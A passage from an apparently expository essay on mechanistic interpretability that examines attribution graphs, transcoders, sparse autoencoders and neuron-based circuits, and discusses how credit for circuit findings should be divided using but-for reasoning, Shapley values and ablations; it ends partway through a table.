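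After pruning by the first rule, the graph would show a clean chain from the token through the feature to the output, although 40% of the influence starts in errors. A reader who looks only at the diagram would therefore get too favourable an impression. The two scores do not improve, because Ameisen and colleagues count everything they prune as error. A second pass then removes weak edges. It multiplies each edge by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the strongest edges that together make up 98% of the total.

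To show what pruning costs, they pruned the graph for one prompt, about the acronym of a fictional organisation, at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04, but removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. The researchers who chose the thresholds describe them as arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that a person can read. With the default settings, pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Others have kept the method with small changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for instance, uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

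The influence matrix and the pruning algorithm need no dictionary, because they work on any weighted graph without loops. They also account for much of the reduction in graph size that one might attribute to a sparse dictionary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, trained transcoders on GPT-2 at several levels of sparsity and pruned the resulting graphs by different amounts. For a given final graph size, the best results came from training a dictionary with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph, then pruning the excess. Relying on the dictionary's sparsity alone gave worse replacement scores, and so did pruning too much. Still, pruning can only select from the features in the dictionary.

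### Labels, supernodes and the interface

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features have no labels. A researcher has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it, the words it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

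"Circuit Tracing" presents an interactive interface for studying attribution graphs. The interface shows what feeds into a node and what the node feeds into, displays example texts for each feature, and lets the user collect important nodes in a smaller graph. The paper lists it among the eight main choices that define the method. The paper also says that the core logic of its graphs is essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, and names four differences from that study and another early one on transcoders: the cross-layer dictionary, a more global pruning algorithm, error nodes and more powerful visualisation. The last three of these claimed improvements concern the graph rather than the dictionary. Counting improvements doesn't show how much each one mattered, but a good interface probably matters a great deal when a person has to inspect hundreds of features for every prompt.

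The researcher then merges features with the same role into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researcher draws the three as one box in the diagram. Grouping is necessary because the dictionary often divides concepts more finely than the explanation requires. When the team looked for a feature meaning "say 'during'" in twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, no feature was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

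Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features by automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they relied on judgement. This leaves considerable freedom in what a group contains. For example, their "Michael Jordan" supernode for a question about his sport includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. They do not measure how coherent their groups are and leave readers to judge. They also deliberately don't score the simplified diagrams, which often leave out necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a math problem". The completeness of 0.70 in the table above is for a graph of 55 nodes, and a diagram with a handful of boxes would explain less.

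In arithmetic, the researchers had a rare chance to check their feature labels, because they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. One feature seemed to stand for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, because no complete set of cases exists for them.

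Grouping and labelling require units that a person can interpret, whatever kind of dictionary or network they come from. Feature quality matters most in these two tasks, where neurons with several unrelated meanings would be the greatest handicap. Hanna and colleagues called both "highly manual" in November 2025, but automation has started. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* presents a pipeline that selects features by influence and sorts them into supernodes, and *ADAG* uses prompts to describe supernodes made of neurons.

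### Testing the graph by intervention

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may produce the same output through a different mechanism. Researchers test this by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

With a cross-layer transcoder, adding a feature's decoder vector at every layer risks counting its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use constrained patching, in which they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally. Attention patterns stay frozen here as well.

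For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, which fits the two-path explanation well. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92 (from 6 + 6), and the model answered 91. The researchers advise treating such numerology skeptically.

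Some successful predictions don't support the graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. If you reduce A, the input to B falls by the change in A's activation times the fixed weight between them. This follows from how the edge was calculated, whatever else happens in the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. If the patched range ends at B's layer, confirmation is guaranteed. The real tests are whether C changes and whether the word becomes less likely, since both depend on how the original MLPs respond.

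Hanna and Ameisen tested direct effects separately from knock-on effects. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". The graphs showed features for the planned word feeding into features for the right article. Setting the planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five helped models that had got the article wrong, while multiplying random features did not. To check whether the "accountant" features were simply promoting "an" directly, they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, and a test of the direct edges could not have provided it.

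Ameisen and colleagues also ran larger tests on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Indirect influence predicted this change best, followed by direct edges and then the features' activations. This supports pruning by influence.

They then compared each feature's influence on every later feature with the effect of removing the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was fairly high at 0.72, and few pairs had strong influence but no effect. However, the comparison includes pairs with direct edges, where agreement is almost guaranteed, and it ignores whether an effect was positive or negative, so the correlation probably overstates how well the graphs predict knock-on effects.

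The most demanding test compares how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 means a perfect match. The discrepancies grew with each layer. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could be far off, more so with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that the frozen denominators cause much of the size error, because they prevent the local model from rescaling a change as the original would.

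The successful interventions in the case studies were easier tests, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether the effect went in the expected direction, and tried several layer ranges and chose the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed too little. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their usual activation. The evidence is therefore stronger for the main steps of a circuit than for particular edges or their strengths.

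Interventions don't require a dictionary. Before attribution graphs existed, researchers had already tested proposed mechanisms by changing neurons or directions found with linear probes. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues see the special value of the graphs in suggesting hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought to test.

### What the graphs leave out

By default, a graph contains only active features, so it can't show that a feature was inactive because something suppressed it. A researcher has to suspect the suppression first, for example after comparing two similar prompts, and then add the inactive feature by hand.

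Frozen attention is a more serious limitation. The graph shows the information that attention moves from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Small transformers do this with induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't show the role of "Aunt", so it explains only that the model said "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a regression, because previous methods could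 explain the behaviour.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then looked further on their own and found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. The researchers still could not explain the whole mechanism.

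Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and that they concentrated on cases where attention was not central. The published circuits are therefore not a representative sample of what language models do. Transcoders can't overcome the limitation, because they replace only MLPs. Hanna and colleagues point to recent work that tries to overcome it with sparse autoencoders trained on attention or on the residual stream, which would give autoencoders a use in circuit tracing that transcoders don't have.

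## What it means for one component to earn the credit

Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, an attribution graph and interventions together, so the findings alone don't show how much each contributed. People who argue about credit may also mean different things by the word, and four meanings matter here.

A component has but-for credit if researchers would not have made the finding without it, which depends on what else they could have used. The idea comes from counterfactual theories of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Hume stated it in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis worked it out in 1973. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

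Marginal credit is the value that a component adds to a given set of other components. To state it, you need to specify those other components and a measure of value, such as the share of a circuit's steps that researchers identify. A cross-layer transcoder might add a lot to an attribution graph method that would otherwise use neurons, but little to one that would otherwise use per-layer transcoders.

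A method has enabling credit if a later method grew out of it. It can have this credit for a finding even if nobody used it to make the finding.

Finally, a component can earn credit for one part of a finding. A finding about a step in the model's computation requires proposing the step, describing what it represents and confirming that the original model uses it. On the Dallas prompt, the graph showed features between "Dallas" and "Austin", researchers labeled some of them "Texas", and interventions confirmed that these features affect the answer.

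A tool can earn one of these kinds of credit without earning another. A sparse autoencoder feature led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so the autoencoder deserves credit for proposing the problem. Confirming the problem only required looking at the prompts. The autoencoder's but-for credit is doubtful, because the researchers think they could plausibly have found the problem without it, given more time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar case, in which the researchers thought only sparse autoencoder probes could reveal misleading patterns in a dataset, then found that a simple check with ordinary probes also worked.

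### Why the order of components changes their shares

In an invented case with two components, a dictionary and graph machinery, a complete account of some circuit is worth 1. Researchers would get an account worth 0.3 with the dictionary alone, one worth 0.5 with the graph machinery alone (run on neurons), and the complete account with both.

A component's but-for share is the value lost when that component is removed. Without the dictionary, the value falls from 1 to 0.5, so the dictionary's share is 0.5. Without the graph machinery, it falls to 0.3, so the machinery's share is 0.7. The shares add up to 1.2, which is more than the total value of 1.

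The excess arises because the components are worth more together than separately. Their separate values add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 exists only when both are present. Removing either one destroys that 0.2, so both but-for shares include it. If you add the components one at a time, whichever comes last gets all of it:

| Order | Dictionary adds | Graph machinery adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
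| Graph machinery first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. If $v$ is the value of a set of components, the dictionary $D$ gets

$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(D, G) - v(G)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$$

where $G$ is the graph machinery. With more than two components, you average over every possible order. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends this method for dividing credit among charities and donors. The results always add up to the total, and equivalent contributors get equal shares. It also doesn't matter who came first. If a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity then sends reminders, it is tempting to give the charity all the credit for the extra vaccinations, but with the order reversed the same reasoning would favour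 the government.

Shapley values are less useful for choosing what to do next. A team that already has the graph machinery and is deciding whether to train a dictionary should compare the cost of training with 0.5, the amount the dictionary would add, rather than with its Shapley value of 0.4.

These shares also depend on what counts as one component. In one of Sempere's examples, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as a single contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten organisations that are all necessary. In the invented case, suppose the graph machinery consists of two parts, pruning and everything else, and is worth nothing unless both are present. The dictionary's share then falls from 0.40 to 0.37, although the dictionary is just as useful as before. With six necessary parts, its share falls to 0.33.

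Researchers have used Shapley values to divide the credit for progress in AI between better algorithms and other factors, mainly computing power. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes between 25% and 70% of the improvement to algorithms in most cases, depending on the two image classifiers compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the same approach and found weak support for the view that computing power had mattered more since 2014. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most important algorithmic gains depend on computing power, so their measured size changes with scale and with the model chosen for comparison. A dictionary's contribution could likewise vary with the size of the language model and with the units the dictionary replaces.

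The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that when the causes of a single event interact, they can't be given numerical shares of it. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. On this view, the 0.2 belongs to the combination, and giving half of it to each component is only a convention.

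### Three hard cases

The numbers are least informative when components can replace each other or are useless apart. In each of these cases the complete account is again worth 1:

| Case | A alone | B alone | But-for shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both did the work, and either would have been enough | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| A did the work while B stood ready | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
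| A and B are useless apart | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Philosophers call the case in the top row overdetermination. In Sempere's example, Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton, and Newton would have invented it without Leibniz, so neither man has any but-for credit. The same would be true of two dictionaries if researchers had built a graph with each and both graphs had shown the Texas step. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many authors take such cases to show that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Lewis did not, because he thought people have no clear judgements about them. Splitting the credit equally seems reasonable here, since both components did the same work.

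Shapley values seem wrong in the middle row, which is a case of preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it and Billy didn't. Shapley values give them half the credit each, because they are calculated from what each could have done rather than what happened.

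Lewis later proposed separating Suzy from Billy by asking whether a small change to each throw would have changed how the bottle shattered. A lighter rock from Suzy would have, but a similar change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. By this test, Anthropic's transcoder clearly contributed to the findings, because slightly different features would have led the researchers to draw different supernodes and write different labels. Changes to a sparse autoencoder that nobody ran would have altered nothing. A proof that sparse autoencoders could have found the same circuits would reduce the transcoder's but-for credit and give people a reason to try sparse autoencoders next time, but it would not show that sparse autoencoders did find those circuits.

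The test is too broad in other cases. A heavy dinner can slow down a poison and so change when and how someone dies, but few people would call the dinner a cause of death. Similarly, the order in which an interface lists features may affect the details of a diagram without contributing much to the discovery.

In the bottom row, both components are necessary, like Lewontin's bricks and mortar. A defender of either one can truthfully say that the finding depended on it. This is misleading only if it implies that the other component mattered less.

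### Credit for earlier methods

A method can earn credit for a finding by enabling the work that led to it, even if there were several steps in between. Dunefsky and colleagues presented transcoders as a variant of sparse autoencoders, Ameisen and colleagues built on transcoders, and Anthropic's findings followed. Lewis counts the first event in any chain of causal dependence as a cause of the last, and historians often explain events this way.

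The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Douglas Ehring. Jones puts potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. It seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition, because a yellow flame would also have caused it. One solution is to state the alternatives. The salts explain why the flame was purple rather than yellow, but the ignition only required a flame rather than no flame.

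Research on sparse autoencoders may explain why the attribution graphs contained sparse features rather than some other units. This gives sparse autoencoders a claim to the Texas finding only if sparse features mattered for it. If researchers could have found the same step just as easily among neurons, the choice of sparse features would have made no difference to the finding.

Sparse autoencoders helped make the findings from transcoders and attribution graphs possible, but so did sparse coding and the transformer itself. When flowers die because nobody watered them, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although either could have saved them by watering them. Which causes are worth mentioning depends partly on the purpose. Someone writing a history of interpretability has good reason to mention sparse autoencoders, while someone deciding whether to train one next year needs to know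 what it would add now.

### What an ablation study can settle

Machine learning researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an ablation study, in which they remove or replace the component and measure the result again. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes only one change produced the improvement, but readers believe that all of them are necessary. Their main example comes from Melis and colleagues, who studied published improvements to language models and found that gains credited to new architectures came from better tuning of training settings. With equally good tuning, a standard design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

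The same mistake is possible with circuit tracing, which introduced a new dictionary together with new pruning, error nodes and a new interface. An ablation could show how much worse the graphs become without one of these. In the invented case, removing the dictionary would show its but-for share of 0.5, but not that the dictionary alone is worth 0.3. You would have to test every combination of components to calculate the Shapley values. A dictionary and six parts of graph machinery have 128 combinations, many of which make no sense. For example, you can't prune a graph before computing its edges.

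Ablations can also miss components that matter. Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that if two parts of a neural network are each sufficient for an output, removing either one changes little, so both can look irrelevant. Ablating research tools has the same weakness.

Once researchers know about the Texas step, they can look for it in a graph made with a worse dictionary. Finding it would show that the worse graph contains the step, but not that anyone would have noticed it there. An ablation therefore measures credit for describing or confirming a step better than it measures credit for proposing one. A fairer test of proposing would give different tools to people who don't know the answer.

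Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and add that it can require too much computing power. They recommend robustness checks and careful error analysis as other ways to understand a method.

### When a simpler method gets the same result

Comparing a component with a strong baseline, a simpler method implemented well, is one way to look for substitutes. Smith and colleagues explain in their 2025 post that a valuable tool should let people do something they can't already do easily. They would still have been encouraged if a sparse autoencoder had only come close to the best baseline but worked in a substantially different way.

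In the discussion below the post, Neel Nanda, one of its authors, said that no single experiment had changed his mind about sparse autoencoders. He cited known defects of the features as well as the failed applications. Marks replied that some of this evidence should count against interpretability as a whole rather than sparse autoencoders in particular.

Marks drew two conclusions from cases in which a baseline matches a sparse autoencoder. First, the task was less impressive than it seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence for the autoencoder. Second, tasks on which interpretability beats other methods are rarer than people thought, which makes the whole field less important. Which conclusion matters more depends on the baseline. When searching the training data works as well, Marks thinks almost all of the lesson is about interpretability in general. When the baseline is arguably an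 interpretability technique itself, such as using linear probes to find misleading patterns, most of the credit moves from sparse autoencoders to that technique.

Marks accepted the same lesson about his own work after a simple baseline did well on a task for which he had used sparse autoencoder features. He became less confident that his method would work on harder tasks, but maintained that his conceptual argument still held because the baseline would not be available for every problem of that kind. This is a fair reply, but it is a prediction about harder tasks, and the original result now supports it less strongly.

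Arthur Conmy, another author of the post, asked for more than a finding that depended on sparse autoencoders. He saw "a lot of ifs" before sparse autoencoders would directly provide counterfactual value to safety. By that standard, a discovery about rhyming would not be enough, even if nobody could have made it without sparse autoencoders.

For circuit discoveries, which component can lose credit depends on the baseline. If a graph of neurons shows the same step equally clearly, the dictionary loses but-for credit, but the graph method keeps its credit. If another dictionary works equally well in the same graph, the result still supports using a dictionary, but not that particular one. If asking the model a few well-chosen questions is enough to establish the step, the finding is weaker evidence for all of these tools.

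## Changing the dictionary while keeping the graph machinery

Ameisen and colleagues think circuit tracing would still be useful with per-layer transcoders or even neurons. Only the first two of the eight choices that define their method concern the dictionary, and the other six could stay the same. Several groups have since built circuits from other units, which provides some evidence on how much of the credit belongs to the graph machinery.

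### Three kinds of unit in the same graphs

Ameisen and colleagues ran the first comparison themselves, on their 18-layer research model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total. They also used the model's own neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. They chose the threshold at which the neurons scored about as high on an automated interpretability test as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

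| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 | One graph each, for an analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One graph each, for the sentence about patent examiners |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same two graphs |
| Same top next token as the original model | 50% | Lower | Many prompts |

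Only the last row covers many prompts. The other figures come from single graphs, which the researchers linked to show readers what a difference in score looks like. They also plotted average scores over a set of ordinary text prompts, and found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement in method. These averages support the direction of the difference well, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 may not be typical. The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, because the researchers kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

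Thresholded neurons did worst. Both kinds of transcoder beat them substantially on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability, whatever the threshold.

The two patent graphs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length could explain most of this. If 80% of the input to each node comes from features or tokens, about 0.8ⁿ of the influence can be traced back *n* steps without meeting an error node. With the figures in the table, that gives

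$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how per-layer transcoders can explain each step nearly as well and get a much lower replacement score because their graphs have more steps. Whether they deserve the lower score depends on whether the original model takes those steps too.

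Both dictionaries also had the same number of features, which favours the cross-layer transcoder because it takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, it was better on some metrics and only comparable on others.

None of the three options is a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues write that cross-layer transcoders are "presumably" also at least as efficient as per-layer autoencoders, because the autoencoders have as many parameters as per-layer transcoders. The graph comparison doesn't test this inference. The researchers could have drawn graphs with autoencoder features and approximate edges and scored them on the same prompts, which would have been the most relevant test of what sparse autoencoders could contribute to these graphs.

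### The price of shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference in path length with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them all into features at layer 1.

This makes the graph much easier to read, since researchers don't have to label the same concept seven times. It also makes the graph less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, researchers can't trace the path back past that layer.

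However, in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it. They leave open whether the model does work this way, because the per-layer transcoders could also be wrong.

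In 2026, Lange and colleagues argued in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training rewards this kind of shortcut because the loss penalizes active features. Suppose that in the original model, the MLP at layer 1 writes "Copenhagen" and the MLP at layer 8 reads this and writes "Denmark". A faithful dictionary needs two active features, one at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer-1 feature that writes "Copenhagen" there and "Denmark" at layer 8. If Denmark always follows from Copenhagen in the training data, the reconstruction is just as good.

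The shortcut is also cheaper. Let every decoder vector have length 1 and every active feature an activation of 1, with the constant *c* in the penalty set to 4. The two solutions then cost

$$2\tanh(4) \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tanh(4\sqrt{2}) \approx 1.0$$

The single feature has a longer combined decoder vector, but the tanh function has already levelled off, so the second thing it writes adds almost nothing to the penalty.

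An intervention could distinguish the two solutions. If a researcher removed "Copenhagen" from the residual stream at layer 4, the original model would no longer write "Denmark" at layer 8, but the shortcut feature still would, because it fired at layer 1. However, if the answer also depended on a word that attention brings in at layer 5, no feature at layer 1 could produce it, and the transcoder would need a later feature. The incentive to learn a shortcut is therefore strongest for steps that depend only on information already present at the same token. Looking up the country of a named city could well be such a step.

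In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski report what they consider preliminary, indirect evidence from real models that the cross-layer connections in cross-layer transcoders are unfaithful. Using open transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they measured how closely each feature's encoder matches a neuron at the layer it reads from, and how much of its decoder writes to later layers. Features that matched a neuron more closely wrote less to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This evidence is weak because a feature that correctly summarises a computation spread over several layers shouldn't be expected to match a single neuron in one of them.

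Other researchers have tried to make cross-layer transcoders better at what they already do. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared ways of sharing out a fixed number of active features among the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. One version activates 10 features in every layer for each token. Another picks the 360 strongest features for that token, wherever they are. (The paper calls the version with 10 per layer "Per-Layer TopK", but its features write to all later layers, so it is still a cross-layer transcoder.)

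With free allocation, most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features per token, and the last layer received 0.9. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. The two TopK versions had the same training data, size and total number of active features, so this comparison isolates the effect of free allocation, which was modest. A JumpReLU version reached 0.589 and 0.897 with 452 active features.

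But the gain doesn't settle the worry about shortcuts, because a transcoder that relied more on them could also score higher. Zhuo and colleagues explain that the last layers need few features of their own partly because features from earlier layers already write some of their output. The paper evaluates reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, none of which would detect reliance on shortcuts.

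### Circuits made of neurons

Thresholded neurons did badly in the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and the non-profit lab Transluce, suspected that others had been testing neurons in the wrong way. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and must continue it with "have" rather than "has". Some of the four sentence patterns put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

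For each pattern, they ranked neurons or autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the choice of verb form, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. They put the top-ranked units into a circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs, measuring the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

They then tested the circuit's faithfulness by setting every unit outside it to its average activation and measuring how much of the original difference remained. A perfect circuit scores 1. They tested completeness by doing the same to the units inside the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test because nothing outside it can produce the difference. The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different measure. Both tests change activations in the original model, so they provide causal evidence, which the graph scores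 do not.

Earlier work had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as its "neurons". An MLP mixes its neurons together to produce this vector, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. When Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons inside the MLP, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

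The remaining difference came from how effects were estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a unit's activation from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which works much like the edge computation in an attribution graph but lets the gradient pass through the neurons by holding part of their nonlinearity fixed. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. RelP also slightly improved the circuits made of features from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but it improved the neuron circuits more, enough to match them.

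Neurons therefore started far behind the autoencoder features and caught up without anyone training a dictionary. In this experiment, changing how effects were computed made a difference that one could easily have attributed to the units. The autoencoder features gave circuits about as small as those made of neurons, so one can trace a circuit with a sparse autoencoder, but on this task there was little reason to train one.

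The experiment is limited because subject-verb agreement is a simple contrast between two word forms, and a small circuit isn't necessarily one a person can understand. Arora and colleagues also didn't include transcoders in this comparison.

They did, however, repeat one of Anthropic's case studies, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. This directly supports the claim that the graph method can find a meaningful intermediate step without a dictionary. But they already knew from Anthropic's work that such a step might exist, so this is weaker evidence that neurons would have been enough to discover it.

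### What transcoders add to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to circuit analysis that neurons don't. Both had worked on transcoders, Shabalin on the study of skip transcoders and Piotrowski on the *circuit-tracer* library. They noticed that graphs built from per-layer transcoders and from neurons often contained units with nearly the same meaning and connections.

To measure this, they compared the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the same MLPs. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations.

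These shares depend on how strict the definition is. The figures above require a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, ranges from 14% to 59% across transcoders. Even so, much of what many transcoders do in late layers is reproduce existing neurons.

The same holds for attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder except one, where they made up about 38%. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%, and their share fell as the researchers pruned the graphs more heavily.

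The remaining features could be the real contribution of a transcoder or artifacts of training. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When they used TopK transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is barely more than the 20,480 units in the neuron basis if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About half of the recurring features were neuron features. This suggests that most of the remaining features are somewhat arbitrary.

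But the result was different for transcoders with JumpReLU. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and only about 13,000 of the 262,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron, and the researchers have no explanation for them. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the claim that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons may not apply to the dictionaries used for the circuit discoveries.

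Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoders directly. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, usually 32 to 128, and treated positive and negative activations as separate units. Selecting neurons layer by layer is probably fairer to them than using a single threshold for the whole model, since typical activations can be ten times larger in late layers than in early ones.

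Without further changes, these pruned neurons were a poor replacement for the MLPs, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. The researchers then trained a linear map that adjusts the pruned output of each MLP. They measured the result by KL divergence, which is 0 when the replacement model and the original give the same probability to every possible next token. After this light tuning, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but in the comparison on Gemma 3 4B they still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The paper's appendix describes a smaller gap, and ranks neurons ahead of transcoders on reconstruction once the adjustment also includes a direct path from the MLP's input.

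The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That may be true, but the comparison favours neurons because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence and don't describe any such tuning for the transcoders. A transcoder with its own adjusted output might perform as well.

Neurons also did well at sparse probing, in which a classifier is limited to a few units. In every model, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature by an average of 0.01 to 0.07 AUROC across the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. Like the earlier probing results, this is weak evidence about interpretability, because a unit can predict a concept well without representing it.

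The clearest advantage for transcoders came from specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and tested whether a classifier could tell the complete pair from text that contained only one of the two words in its place. They also looked at the text on which the selected unit fired most strongly. These are the results for the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B:

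| Measure | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
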